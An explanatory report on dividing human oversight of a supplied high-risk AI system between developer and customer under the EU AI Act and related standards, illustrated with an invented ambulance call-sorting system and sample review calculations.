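# Dividing human oversight of a supplied AI system between its developer and its customer

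## Human oversight, the parties and the three supply arrangements

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the work people do to keep it under control while it runs. They monitor it, interpret its output, and correct, override or stop it when needed. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires every high-risk system to allow such oversight, according to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an overview from VDE, Germany's association for electrical engineering.

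Organisations often use AI systems that others built. The developer is the organisation that builds the AI system and supplies it to others, and the customer is the one that obtains it and uses it in its own work. Each has part of what oversight requires. If they don't agree on who does what, nobody may be responsible for some of the tasks.

In a hypothetical example, an ambulance service buys an AI system to sort emergency calls. The service receives 1,000 calls a day, 100 of which concern a life-threatening emergency. A dispatcher types notes during the call, the system reads the notes and proposes one of three priorities, and the dispatcher accepts the proposal or changes it. Ten dispatchers work each of two 12-hour shifts. In the developer's tests, the system ranked 5 of every 100 life-threatening calls too low. If it performs the same way at this service, dispatchers will see too low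 a priority on the screen for about 5 life-threatening calls a day.

### What overseeing an AI system consists of

Monitoring comes first, and in the invented ambulance service it happens at two levels. The dispatcher watches the priority of the current call, while a shift supervisor watches the totals, since a sudden fall in the share of top-priority calls could mean that something has broken. Interpreting the output can be difficult because the dispatcher has to know whether a low priority means that the system found no sign of danger in the notes or that the notes contained too little information. Overriding changes one output while the system keeps running. Stopping takes the system out of use, which only helps if the dispatchers can still sort calls by hand. Somebody reviews the records afterwards, because a fault that affects one kind of caller may be invisible in any single call.

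*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight more narrowly, as supervision of a system by one or more people who can usually influence how it runs or what results from it. This includes intervening during a run, reversing a faulty decision and adjusting parameters, but not monitoring system performance or making engineering decisions, even where the person overseeing the system also does that work. The wider definition is more useful for supplied systems because somebody has to watch the supervisor's totals, which may be the first sign of a fault that only the developer can repair.

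A person can hold the title of overseer and still be unable to prevent anything. Sterz and colleagues therefore set four conditions for effective oversight, starting from the premise that its main purpose is to reduce risk:

- causal power, meaning that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk;
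- self-control, meaning that the person can choose that action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to avert the risk.

Self-control is easy to underrate. Their example is a person who supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. The invented ambulance service has a milder version of the same problem. With 5 dangerous errors in 1,000 calls, a dispatcher who handles about 50 calls a shift meets one roughly every four shifts. The system may make other errors in between, such as ranking minor calls too high, but the dangerous ones are rare enough for a dispatcher to stop expecting them. These conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

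The research that Sterz and colleagues review is mixed. People miss wrong outputs, and they also overrule correct ones when they trust the machine too little or themselves too much. But there are also documented cases of operators catching a system's errors. Some critics want evidence that people can oversee a given kind of system before anyone relies on them to do it. Sterz and colleagues also point out the irony that organisations often bring in AI to improve on human judgement, then appoint the same humans to supervise it.

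### Why supply splits the work

An organisation that builds and runs its own system can in principle meet all four conditions by itself. When another organisation supplies the system, the conditions are split between the supplier and the customer.

Causal power depends on both the developer and the customer. The developer determines whether the screen has an override button and whether the stop function works. The customer determines whether a dispatcher may use either without asking a supervisor, and whether anyone responds when they do. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference. Their two examples are a malfunctioning stop button and a workplace that disregards the human's action by default. The first is normally the developer's failure, and the second is the customer's.

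Knowledge is divided more sharply. The developer knows how the system works, including what data went into training, where the tests went badly and what a confidence score means. The customer knows the setting in which the system operates. In the invented ambulance service, the dispatchers know that callers from one valley use a local word for chest pain, which the developer has probably never heard. For oversight to work, each party has to tell the other what it knows. The developer does this mainly through the instructions for use, the document that tells the customer what the system is for, where it fails and how to oversee it. The customer does it by reporting what went wrong. In one case in Sterz and colleagues' paper, a member of a university admissions committee can protect an applicant by disregarding an AI tool's recommendation, then report the problem to the tool's provider, who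 can do something to protect later applicants.

The remaining two conditions depend mostly on the customer, which employs the dispatchers who oversee the system. The customer sets the length of their shifts, the number of calls each dispatcher handles, and their incentives. If a manager treats every override as a delay, dispatchers will soon become reluctant to override the system. The developer has some influence too, because a badly designed screen can also tire dispatchers.

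European law divides oversight in a similar way. According to VDE, Article 14 of the AI Act gives providers design and information duties and gives deployers operational duties.

### Names for the parties and the parts

The main system is the AI system that produces the outputs the customer bought it for. In the invented ambulance service, this is the call sorter. A supporting tool is software that helps people oversee the main system, such as a monitor, an alarm, an explanation display or a log viewer. A third-party component is software, data or a service that is connected to the main system but comes from neither the developer nor the customer.

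Contracts and standards use other names for the parties, and the same word can mean different things from one document to another. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, is the basic AI vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its roles describe activities in the supply and use of AI, while the AI Act attaches legal duties to its own roles. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, outside purely personal activity. The match below is provisional because the Act does not use the ISO roles.

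| ISO/IEC 22989 role | What the organisation does | Nearest role in the AI Act | Where the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Designs, builds and tests AI models or systems | Provider | A contractor may build a system that another firm sells under its own name. The other firm is then the provider. |
| AI provider | Supplies a platform, product or service that uses AI | Provider | A reseller that keeps the maker's name on the product is usually a distributor under the Act. |
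| AI customer | Uses an AI product or service, or passes it to its own users | Deployer | A customer that puts its own name on the system can become its provider. |
| AI partner | Supplies related services such as data, integration, evaluation or auditing | No single equivalent | An integrator that sells the combined system under its own name can be a provider; an auditor is normally neither provider nor deployer. |

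Most of the confusion comes from the word "provider", which ISO/IEC 22989 and the Act use differently. Under ISO/IEC 22989, a provider is an organisation that supplies something, while under the Act the term depends largely on whose name the system carries. The developer in the invented example builds the call sorter and sells it under its own name, so it is both an AI developer and an AI provider in ISO's vocabulary, and the provider under the Act. The ambulance service is the AI customer in ISO's vocabulary and the deployer under the Act. Its dispatchers are users in ISO's vocabulary but, as employees of the deployer, have no separate role under the Act.

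### Four senses of responsibility

A party's role does not by itself determine who is responsible when something goes wrong, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four meanings of "is responsible for" in the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O".

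Causal responsibility means only that A was a cause of the outcome O, not necessarily the sole or most important one. The test is whether A's contribution was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for O. Omissions count, so a missing warning can be a cause.

Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties, moral or legal, that come with a position. Porter and colleagues think it unfair to impose such a duty unless it is clear, suits the context, is feasible and does not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an infeasible duty is requiring a driver to safely take over an autonomous vehicle in under ten seconds.

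Liability means exposure to legal sanction. To prove negligence in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching it. Other kinds of liability have different conditions. Product liability can be strict, meaning it requires no fault, and an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong. Contractual duties, with few exceptions, bind only the parties to the contract.

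A is morally responsible for O only if A caused O, acted voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To be blameworthy, A must also have fallen short of a moral duty or a reasonable standard of care. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot have legal or moral duties. "The system got it wrong" may correctly describe the cause without settling which people or organisations have to answer for the error.

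Porter and colleagues use a hypothetical collision at sea as their example. A remote operator on shore is controlling a crewless ship and sees that it will hit another vessel, but the connection drops before the operator can change its course. The ship switches to autonomous operation. Because of heavy rain and salt on the camera lenses, the collision-avoidance system misses the other vessel, and several of that vessel's crew die. The operator's missing command is a cause of the collision by the test above, and the operator had a legal duty to avoid collisions. But the omission was not voluntary, so they conclude that, at first sight, the operator is not morally responsible for the deaths. They leave open whether the operator could have raised an alarm.

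Further up the supply chain, the ship's owner may have neglected to inspect and maintain the cameras. The installer may have fitted them badly or given poor maintenance instructions. The manufacturer may not have designed them for salt water, and the communications company may have provided inadequate service. These parties owe different duties, and a court could find that several of them breached theirs.

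The person nearest the accident still tends to get the blame. Porter and colleagues discuss the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. They accept that the safety driver was negligent, but she alone carried liability. Uber settled the family's civil claim out of court, and prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable. A dispatcher in the invented ambulance service is in a similar position. If he accepts a low priority for a caller who then dies, he is one of the causes of the death, and checking the priority was his job. Whether he deserves blame depends on what other people chose to show him on the screen and how long they gave him to look at it.

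Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three of their conditions for effective oversight (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) are together sufficient for moral responsibility. If they are right, a dispatcher who lacks the knowledge or the means to catch an error is a poor safeguard, and blaming the dispatcher would be unfair for the same reason. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, but both organisations can use it as a practical test for any task they are about to give to a person on shift.

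Role-responsibility is the only one of the four senses that a developer and a customer can assign in advance, task by task. Causes emerge afterwards from an inquiry, such as a root-cause analysis (which finds why a malfunction happened, beyond restoring service). A clear division of roles makes the later questions easier to answer but doesn't settle them, and harm can occur even when everyone has done their job. Porter and colleagues criticise a UNESCO recommendation for wording that implies anyone with a role in an AI system's life cycle is always liable for what follows.

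### The international guidance and its status

ISO and IEC are also preparing a document on oversight itself, ISO/IEC 42105. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2024) gives guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems throughout the life cycle, for all types of organisation. It extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. According to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a European draft, prEN 18229-3, is intended mainly for a narrower group, the organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

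ISO/IEC 42105 reached the committee-draft stage in December 2024. A draft for public enquiry followed in November 2025, with comments open until 16 February 2026, according to *Information technology* (2025) from DIN, the German standards body. The British catalogue entry, BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is labelled "Current" and "Published" and dated 24 November 2025, but the letters DC in its number mean that it is a draft for comment.

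ISO had probably not published the finished ISO/IEC 42105 by the end of August 2026. The standard is not in *ISO iulie 2026* (standard.md, 2026) or *ISO august 2026* (standard.md, 2026), the lists of new ISO standards on the website of Moldova's standards institute, although the July list includes the next number, ISO/IEC TR 42106. It may have been published since then, so anyone who wants to cite it in a contract should check ISO's catalogue first and name the edition.

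### Three supply arrangements

The working classification of supply arrangements below sorts purchases by who adds what to the main system. The public scope of ISO/IEC 42105 contains no such classification.

| Arrangement | Who supplies what | Who can see what | Who can change what |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer supplies only the main system | The developer supplies the main system and its instructions for use. The customer makes its own arrangements for monitoring, alarms and records. | The developer sees the inner workings, but sees live use only if the customer shares data. The customer sees inputs, outputs and what happens afterwards. | The developer can change the main system. The customer can change its procedures, its own tools and any settings the developer left open. |
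| The developer adds supporting tools | The developer supplies the main system and tools such as an alarm or a log viewer. The customer supplies the people who use them. | The customer also sees whatever the tools display. The developer knows how the tools work and may receive data from them. | The developer can change the main system and the tools. The customer can change staffing, procedures and perhaps alarm thresholds. |
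| The customer adds third-party components | The developer supplies the main system. The customer chooses a component from another supplier and has it connected. | Each supplier sees inside its own part. The customer sees what passes between the parts, if it keeps records there. | Each supplier can change its own part. The customer can replace or disconnect the component. |

In the first arrangement, the fictional ambulance service receives the call sorter and a manual. If the supervisor wants to know how often dispatchers override the system, the service has to set up the count itself. In the second, the developer also delivers an alarm for unusual patterns and a display showing which words in the notes led to each priority. The dispatchers can see more, but they now depend on the developer for both the proposed priority and the means of checking it.

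In the third arrangement, the invented service connects another company's speech-transcription service to the sorter, which then reads a transcript of the call instead of the dispatcher's typed notes. If a transcript drops the word "not" from "he is not breathing", the sorter may propose a low priority even though it is working as its developer intended. The developer has never examined the transcription service, and the transcription company may not know that anyone is using its product to rank emergencies.

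Purchases mix these arrangements. A customer may take the developer's alarm and also connect somebody else's transcription, and then the divisions of work for both arrangements apply. Hosting also matters, because a developer that runs the system on its own servers can usually see far more of its daily use than one that installs it on the customer's machines. Components that the developer bought and built into the product before delivery count here as part of the main system, because the customer did not choose them and may not know they exist.

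## Establishing each party's legal role

An organisation's duties under the AI Act depend on its role, which can change after the sale. The Act does not prescribe a method for determining that role. The four questions below follow the Act's definitions and its rules on role changes.

1. Is the system high-risk? If not, the duties described here do not apply unless somebody later gives it a high-risk purpose.
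2. Whose name is on it? That organisation is normally the provider.
3. Has anyone else put their name on it, substantially modified it or changed its purpose? That organisation may have become the provider.
4. Who uses it under their own authority? That organisation is the deployer.

In the invented example, the call sorter is high-risk and nobody else has rebranded or changed it, so the developer remains the provider and the ambulance service is the deployer.

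One organisation can hold both roles. If the invented service had paid a contractor to build a sorter and had then used it under its own name, it would have been the provider from the first day, as well as the deployer. A developer based outside the EU is still the provider if it sells the system in the EU.

### Whether the system is high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways, according to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The first covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under the EU product laws in Annex I, if that product needs an outside assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, except where a system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending out ambulances, so it covers the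 invented call sorter. The exception probably would not apply, because a wrong priority can delay an ambulance.

The provider's intended purpose for a system decides its classification. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains a definition of intended purpose that includes what the provider states in the instructions for use, technical documentation and sales material. If a developer's manual describes a general text sorter but its brochure recommends the product to ambulance control rooms, the use described in the brochure is also part of the intended purpose.

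In July 2026 EU legislators narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its recitals, software that only assists users, improves efficiency or adds convenience has no safety function. A component whose failure would endanger people or property still counts as a safety component.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) belong to a set of drafts from May 2026 that explain these tests. They are not binding, though national authorities will probably use them as a benchmark. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category, so the invented service cannot argue that its sorter is low-risk because a dispatcher confirms every priority. Arthur Cox also notes that the Commission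 would classify several connected AI systems as one system if they jointly influence a decision about a person, so a customer does not escape the rules by splitting a task between two products.

### What the provider and the deployer each have to do

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 14(3) sets out two kinds of oversight measure, and a system may need one or both. The provider builds the first kind into the system before sale, where technically feasible. The provider also identifies the second kind before sale, but the deployer carries it out.

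In the invented example, the developer builds in the override button and the stop function. A measure for the deployer would be a rule that a second dispatcher rereads the notes whenever the system gives a caller with chest pain the lowest priority. The developer has to devise and write down the rule, and the ambulance service has to find the second dispatcher. The developer therefore plans part of the customer's work, often with little knowledge of the control room. However, Article 14(3) requires such measures to be appropriate for the deployer to implement, and a rule that ten dispatchers could not follow on a normal shift would arguably not meet that requirement.

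Article 14(4) lists what the finished system must enable the people overseeing it to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

The deployer learns its share of the oversight from the instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must describe the oversight measures, the intended purpose, the tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. For the invented sorter, the accuracy entry would include the 5 in every 100 life-threatening calls that it ranked too low. If the developer knows that very short notes make this worse, it must state that too. The instructions must also cover maintenance,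 any changes the provider planned in advance and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs (the system's automatic records of events).

The provider must give the system's performance for particular groups of people, and specifications for the input data, only "when appropriate", so the manual may contain neither. The invented service would want both because it serves a valley with its own dialect, and it should ask for them before signing.

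*Article 26*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It remains free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's measures.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
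| Controls and displays | Builds them in where technically feasible | Uses them as the instructions describe |
| Measures for staff | Identifies them before the sale and describes them | Carries them out with its own staff and resources |
| People | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assigns competent, trained people and gives them authority and support |
| Input data | Specifies what the system needs, when appropriate | Ensures that the data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
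| Monitoring | Collects and reviews experience from use | Monitors operation on the basis of the instructions and informs the provider where relevant |
| Logs | Designs the system to record events, and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |

Article 26 only partly covers the conditions for effective oversight proposed by Sterz and colleagues. It requires competence and training, which give a dispatcher knowledge, and authority, which lets the dispatcher act on it. But the article does not mention workload, boredom or a manager who dislikes overrides. "Necessary support" may include a manageable number of calls, but the Act does not define the term.

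The monitoring duty is weak in a different way when the instructions are vague, because the deployer relies on them to monitor the system. If the developer of the invented sorter never states what share of calls is normally rated top priority, the shift supervisor has no baseline for judging a sudden fall, and the service would have to work out its own.

The duty to keep logs depends on who controls them. If the developer runs the sorter on its own servers and the ambulance service receives no copy, the developer keeps the logs and the service has to negotiate access. If the sorter runs on the service's machines, the service probably has to keep them. The deployer must also notify others when a risk or a serious incident comes to light, and must suspend use if it is a risk.

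A deployer owes some duties to people outside the supply relationship. It must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them at work. If it uses an Annex III system to help make decisions about people, it must tell those people. A public authority must check that the system is in the EU's register and may not use it if it isn't. Public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, generally have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. That assessment describes how they carry out human oversight, so the invented service would have to put its arrangements in writing.

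The July 2026 amendment also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now support the development of their staff's AI skills, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level. The amendment does not weaken the duty to train the people who oversee a high-risk system, which remains in Article 26.

### How a customer becomes the provider

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* reproduces the amended text, under which a customer or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk.

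Rebranding is the easiest to recognise. If the invented ambulance service offered the call sorter to neighbouring services under its own name, it would become the provider even if it had not changed the code. This is the only situation in which Article 25(1) allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently.

Substantial modification takes more working out. The definition in Article 3 and the rule in Article 25(1)(b) together give a test with four steps:

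1. Did somebody change the system after it went on the market or into service?
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in its initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's technical requirements? If so, the change is not substantial.
3. If not, does the change affect compliance with those requirements, or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system? Either is enough.
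4. Is the system still high-risk afterwards? If so, whoever made the change becomes the provider.

The customer can often answer the second step from the instructions for use, which must list the changes the provider planned. If the invented service adjusts a setting within a range on that list, it remains a deployer. If it instead retrains the sorter on notes from its own past calls, to teach it the valley's word for chest pain, it makes a change the developer did not plan. The retraining may alter how often the sorter ranks emergencies too low, and accuracy is one of the Act's technical requirements, so the service may well have become the provider. The service could argue that a change which improves accuracy does not "affect" compliance, but the definition does not settle the point.

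The service would be safer asking the developer to retrain the sorter. The developer would then remain the provider, although a substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment, according to the AI Act Service Desk's FAQ. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a law-firm blog post, suggests that customers generally can't substantially modify off-the-shelf tools with a specific function, presumably because they lack the access. A customer with permission to retrain or reconfigure its product has more reason to be careful.

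Article 25(1)(c) covers a system that becomes high-risk because somebody changes its purpose. According to Data Protection Report, an organisation can become a provider by using a general-purpose generative AI tool for a high-risk purpose, or by creating an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks for its user) to sift CVs. On this reading, a customer can become a provider without altering the software. If the invented service bought a general writing assistant and its staff began using it to rank emergency calls, the service would become the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without its purchasing department noticing.

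This rule cannot apply to the call sorter, which was high-risk from the start. If the service began using the sorter's output to rate its dispatchers, which is also a high-risk purpose, it is unclear whether this would be a substantial modification. The definition includes a change to the assessed purpose, but it begins with "a change to an AI system", which may not cover a new use of unchanged software.

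An organisation that only meant to use a product takes on heavy duties when it becomes the new provider. Under Article 16 it must ensure that the system meets the technical requirements, run a quality management system, put the system through a conformity assessment, register it where required and correct faults. It must also keep the technical documentation for 10 years. Data Protection Report points out that compiling this documentation after development is harder than doing it during development. It would be harder still for an ambulance service that took no part in the development.

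### What the first provider still owes

Once a customer becomes the provider, the original provider no longer has that role for that specific system. It remains the provider of the copies it sold to other customers, assuming nobody has changed them. It must also cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the information, technical access and other help needed to comply with the Act.

The July 2026 amendment made this duty more concrete. Under Article 25(2) the original provider's help must now include, where relevant:

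- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's obligations;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The hypothetical service that retrained its sorter may need the information on failure modes most urgently. To tell whether retraining made the sorter better or worse, the service has to know which life-threatening calls the original version ranked too low in the developer's tests, or at least what those calls had in common. It also needs a way to run the old and new versions on the same notes. "Targeted" access probably does not include a right to inspect everything, and the original provider can still protect its trade secrets and confidential business information.

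The original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception seems to cover only systems that were not already high-risk, so it would not apply to the call sorter. It could matter a great deal for general-purpose products. If the terms of the writing assistant in the invented example ruled out high-risk uses, the ambulance service would have all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25(2) to the documentation it needs to fulfil them. A customer should therefore check for such a clause before giving a general tool a new task.

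Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with most of the system's component suppliers.

### When the rules apply and what guidance exists

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Legislators postponed the rules from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively, because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that supervise and assess AI systems. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, had announced in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

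The Commission had proposed to start the rules only once standards and guidance were available. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE. So unless they amend the Act again, the duties will begin on those dates even if the standards and guidance are missing. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

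Before the dates moved, the AI Act Service Desk said that the Act would cover systems already on the market only after a significant modification, with a separate deadline in 2030 for those that public authorities use. A public ambulance service that buys a sorter before December 2027 should check how the amended Act treats that system. The service may still want the contract to follow the Act's division of duties, because the system could be in use for years after the rules start to apply.

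Customers have little official guidance on role changes so far. In December 2025 the Commission announced that its AI Office would develop guidelines on value-chain responsibilities during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate planned guidelines on those responsibilities and on substantial modification. CERRE's paper described both as still in development in June 2026.

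Neither seems to have appeared by late November 2026. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) in July, but they concern matters such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was consulting in November on a template for the fundamental rights assessment. The May drafts deal only with classification.

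The missing guidelines matter most for systems that change often. Schnurr argues in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* that clearer rules on substantial modification, changes of purpose and information sharing would help place responsibility with the organisations best able to manage the risk. Until those rules exist, a customer that plans to retrain a system or give it a new purpose should record why it believes its role will stay the same and get the developer's view in writing. These steps do not bind a regulator, but they make it easier to find a mistake early.

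### Colorado's law and Japan's guidelines

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 (2024) also divides duties between developers and deployers, but it focuses more narrowly on discrimination in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. As enacted, it required developers to give deployers documentation of a system's known limitations and how to use and monitor it. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact and tell consumers that the system was in use. A person who received an adverse decision could appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

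The Colorado text therefore places human review after the decision, while Article 14 concerns people who can intervene as the system runs. An appeal may help someone refused a loan, but it would not help an emergency caller who needed an ambulance an hour ago. The bill resembles Article 25 in one respect, because it counts anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies a system as a developer. The legislature later postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 and may have amended or replaced it since, so anyone doing business in Colorado should check the current statute.

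Japan's voluntary *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries issued in 2024, define three roles. An AI developer builds the model or system, an AI provider incorporates it into a product or service, and an AI business user uses the result in its work. The provider role fits the common case where one company trains a model and another turns it into a call sorter. Under the AI Act, the second company would normally be the provider of the call sorter, and the first would be a supplier to that company.

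## Dividing oversight when the developer supplies only the main system

When the developer supplies only the main system, it does most of its share of the oversight work before the sale. The instructions for use therefore have to contain almost everything the developer knows about overseeing the system.

CEN/CENELEC's draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, breaks this work into smaller tasks than the AI Act does. The German comment period for the draft ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026. VDE's overview uses an older number for it, EN 18229-1. The draft's contents list is public, but its headings give only the subjects of the requirements. The table below therefore combines those subjects with the duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the Act.

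| Task | Developer | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risks | Works out how the system can fail and whom that would harm | Describes local conditions that the developer's tests may have left out |
| Set reaction times | Works out how quickly somebody must act to prevent each kind of harm | Confirms that its staff can act that quickly |
| Provide controls | Builds in ways to override and reverse outputs and to stop the system safely | Allows staff to use the controls and keeps a manual procedure ready |
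| Write the instructions | Describes limits, test results and the measures left to the customer | Checks before signing that it can carry out those measures |
| Prepare people | Explains what overseers need to know and how to read the output | Selects, trains and authorises staff, and sets their workload |
| Watch the system | Describes what normal operation looks like | Watches live operation and intervenes |
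| Review past outputs | Explains which outputs to check and why | Checks them and reports errors to the developer |

A risk scenario describes one way the system could cause harm. The call sorter in the invented ambulance service has at least two. It can rank a life-threatening call too low, so help arrives late, or rank a minor call too high, so no ambulance is free for someone who needs it more. The developer can foresee both from its tests. But unless the service tells it, the developer won't know that snow closes a mountain road every winter, which makes the second scenario worse.

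The reaction time is how long people have to prevent the harm once the error occurs. If the caller's husband is in cardiac arrest, only the dispatcher on the line can correct the priority in time. If he is bleeding internally, a colleague who rereads the notes a few minutes later may still be able to help. The draft has headings for continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review, and which of these can work depends on the reaction time. A weekly review might reveal that the sorter ranks callers from one valley too low, but too late for everyone who called that week.

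The draft also has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state, which is useful because a product may have one of these functions and lack another. In the invented control room, a dispatcher disregards a proposal by deciding without it and overrides it by entering a different priority. Reversing an output means undoing its effects, such as by calling back an ambulance, and software can do only part of that. A safe stop must keep the typed notes on the screen and the waiting calls in order, and the dispatchers need regular practice in sorting calls by hand.

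VDE expects the finished standard to cover the competence requirements that developers put in their instructions. Before buying, a customer could then compare these requirements with the skills of its staff. The customer also needs to revisit its own arrangements later, and the draft has a heading on reviewing oversight assignments. If the ambulance service removes one dispatcher from the night shift, it has changed its oversight even though the sorter is the same.

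For customers, the most important heading may be "Limitations on residual risk", in the clause on measures that the deployer carries out. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. The heading doesn't show what the limits are, but without any, a developer could leave a serious weakness in the product, write a measure for the customer's staff into the manual and treat the risk as dealt with.

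### Why reviewing flagged calls does not find the missed ones

The invented ambulance service first introduces the sorter in the smaller of its two control rooms, which takes 400 of the service's 1,000 daily calls. Of those 400 calls, 20 are life-threatening. The sorter flags a call by proposing the top priority. It flags 95% of the life-threatening calls, as it did in the developer's tests, and 10% of the other 380.

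| Calls per day (invented figures) | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other | 38 | 342 | 380 |
| Total | 57 | 343 | 400 |

The service appoints a reviewer to reread the notes of every flagged call. At 4 minutes each, the 57 calls take 3.8 staff hours a day. The work has some value, because two-thirds of the flagged calls are not life-threatening and the reviewer can free ambulances for other patients. But the life-threatening call that the sorter missed is not among the 57. The review could run for years without finding a miss, and a manager who read only its records might conclude that the sorter never misses an emergency.

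To find misses, somebody has to look at the calls the sorter did not flag. Rereading a random 10% of the 343, about 34 calls, takes another 2.3 hours. If the sorter misses one call a day, there is a 1 in 10 chance each day that the sample includes it, so the reviewer finds a miss about every ten days on average. The reviewer also has about a 35% chance of finding none in ten days. If the sorter began to miss two calls a day, the reviewer would find about six a month instead of three, and could take a while to recognise the change.

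The dispatchers also provide some evidence, because they may raise a priority that the sorter set too low. The service should count these corrections, although they include only the errors that somebody noticed. Ambulance crews are probably a better source because they see the patient. Comparing their reports with the original priorities would reveal many of the misses within days, but not the cases in which the service sent no ambulance.

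Somebody should have told the service that its review could not find missed emergencies, and the developer was in the best position to do so because it knew the sorter's miss rate from its own tests. Article 14 also requires the developer to identify the customer's oversight measures, and a check that covers only flagged calls cannot catch the most dangerous error, a missed emergency. The Act does not explicitly require the developer to explain what each check would fail to find, but a developer that takes effective oversight seriously would explain it anyway.

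The developer may also know which unflagged calls are most likely to be misses. Suppose its tests show that half of the missed calls had notes shorter than ten words, and that 34 of the service's 343 unflagged calls have notes that short. Checking those 34 would take the same 2.3 hours as the random sample but would find a miss about every two days. The service would still need a smaller random sample, because the other half of the misses have notes of ten words or more.

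The customer has to do the rest of the calculation, because only the service knows that 20 of its 400 calls are life-threatening. The developer may have tested the sorter on a collection in which half the calls were emergencies, so it should give separate rates for life-threatening calls and other calls. A single accuracy figure would be misleading, because the sorter handles 361 of the 400 calls correctly, or about 90%, while a useless system that never flagged anything would handle 380 correctly, or 95%.

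The same figures illustrate the problem of residual risk. A developer could nominally deal with the missed emergency by writing in its manual that the customer must check every unflagged call. Those checks would take almost 23 hours a day, enough to occupy one extra person on each 12-hour shift, and the checkers would read 342 harmless calls for every dangerous one.

### Who has to counter automation bias

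In the smaller control room, a dispatcher encounters a missed emergency only about once in eight shifts, so automation bias is a serious risk. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 requires only the provider to enable awareness of the bias, while Article 26, on deployers, does not mention it. They trace this to European product-safety law, which focuses on the company that supplies the product.

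Many causes of automation bias lie outside the developer's control. The research they review links it to tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions. It also depends on what information the system presents and how. In the invented service, the developer could have the screen ask for the dispatcher's own priority before it displays the sorter's proposal, but it can't shorten the dispatcher's 12-hour shift.

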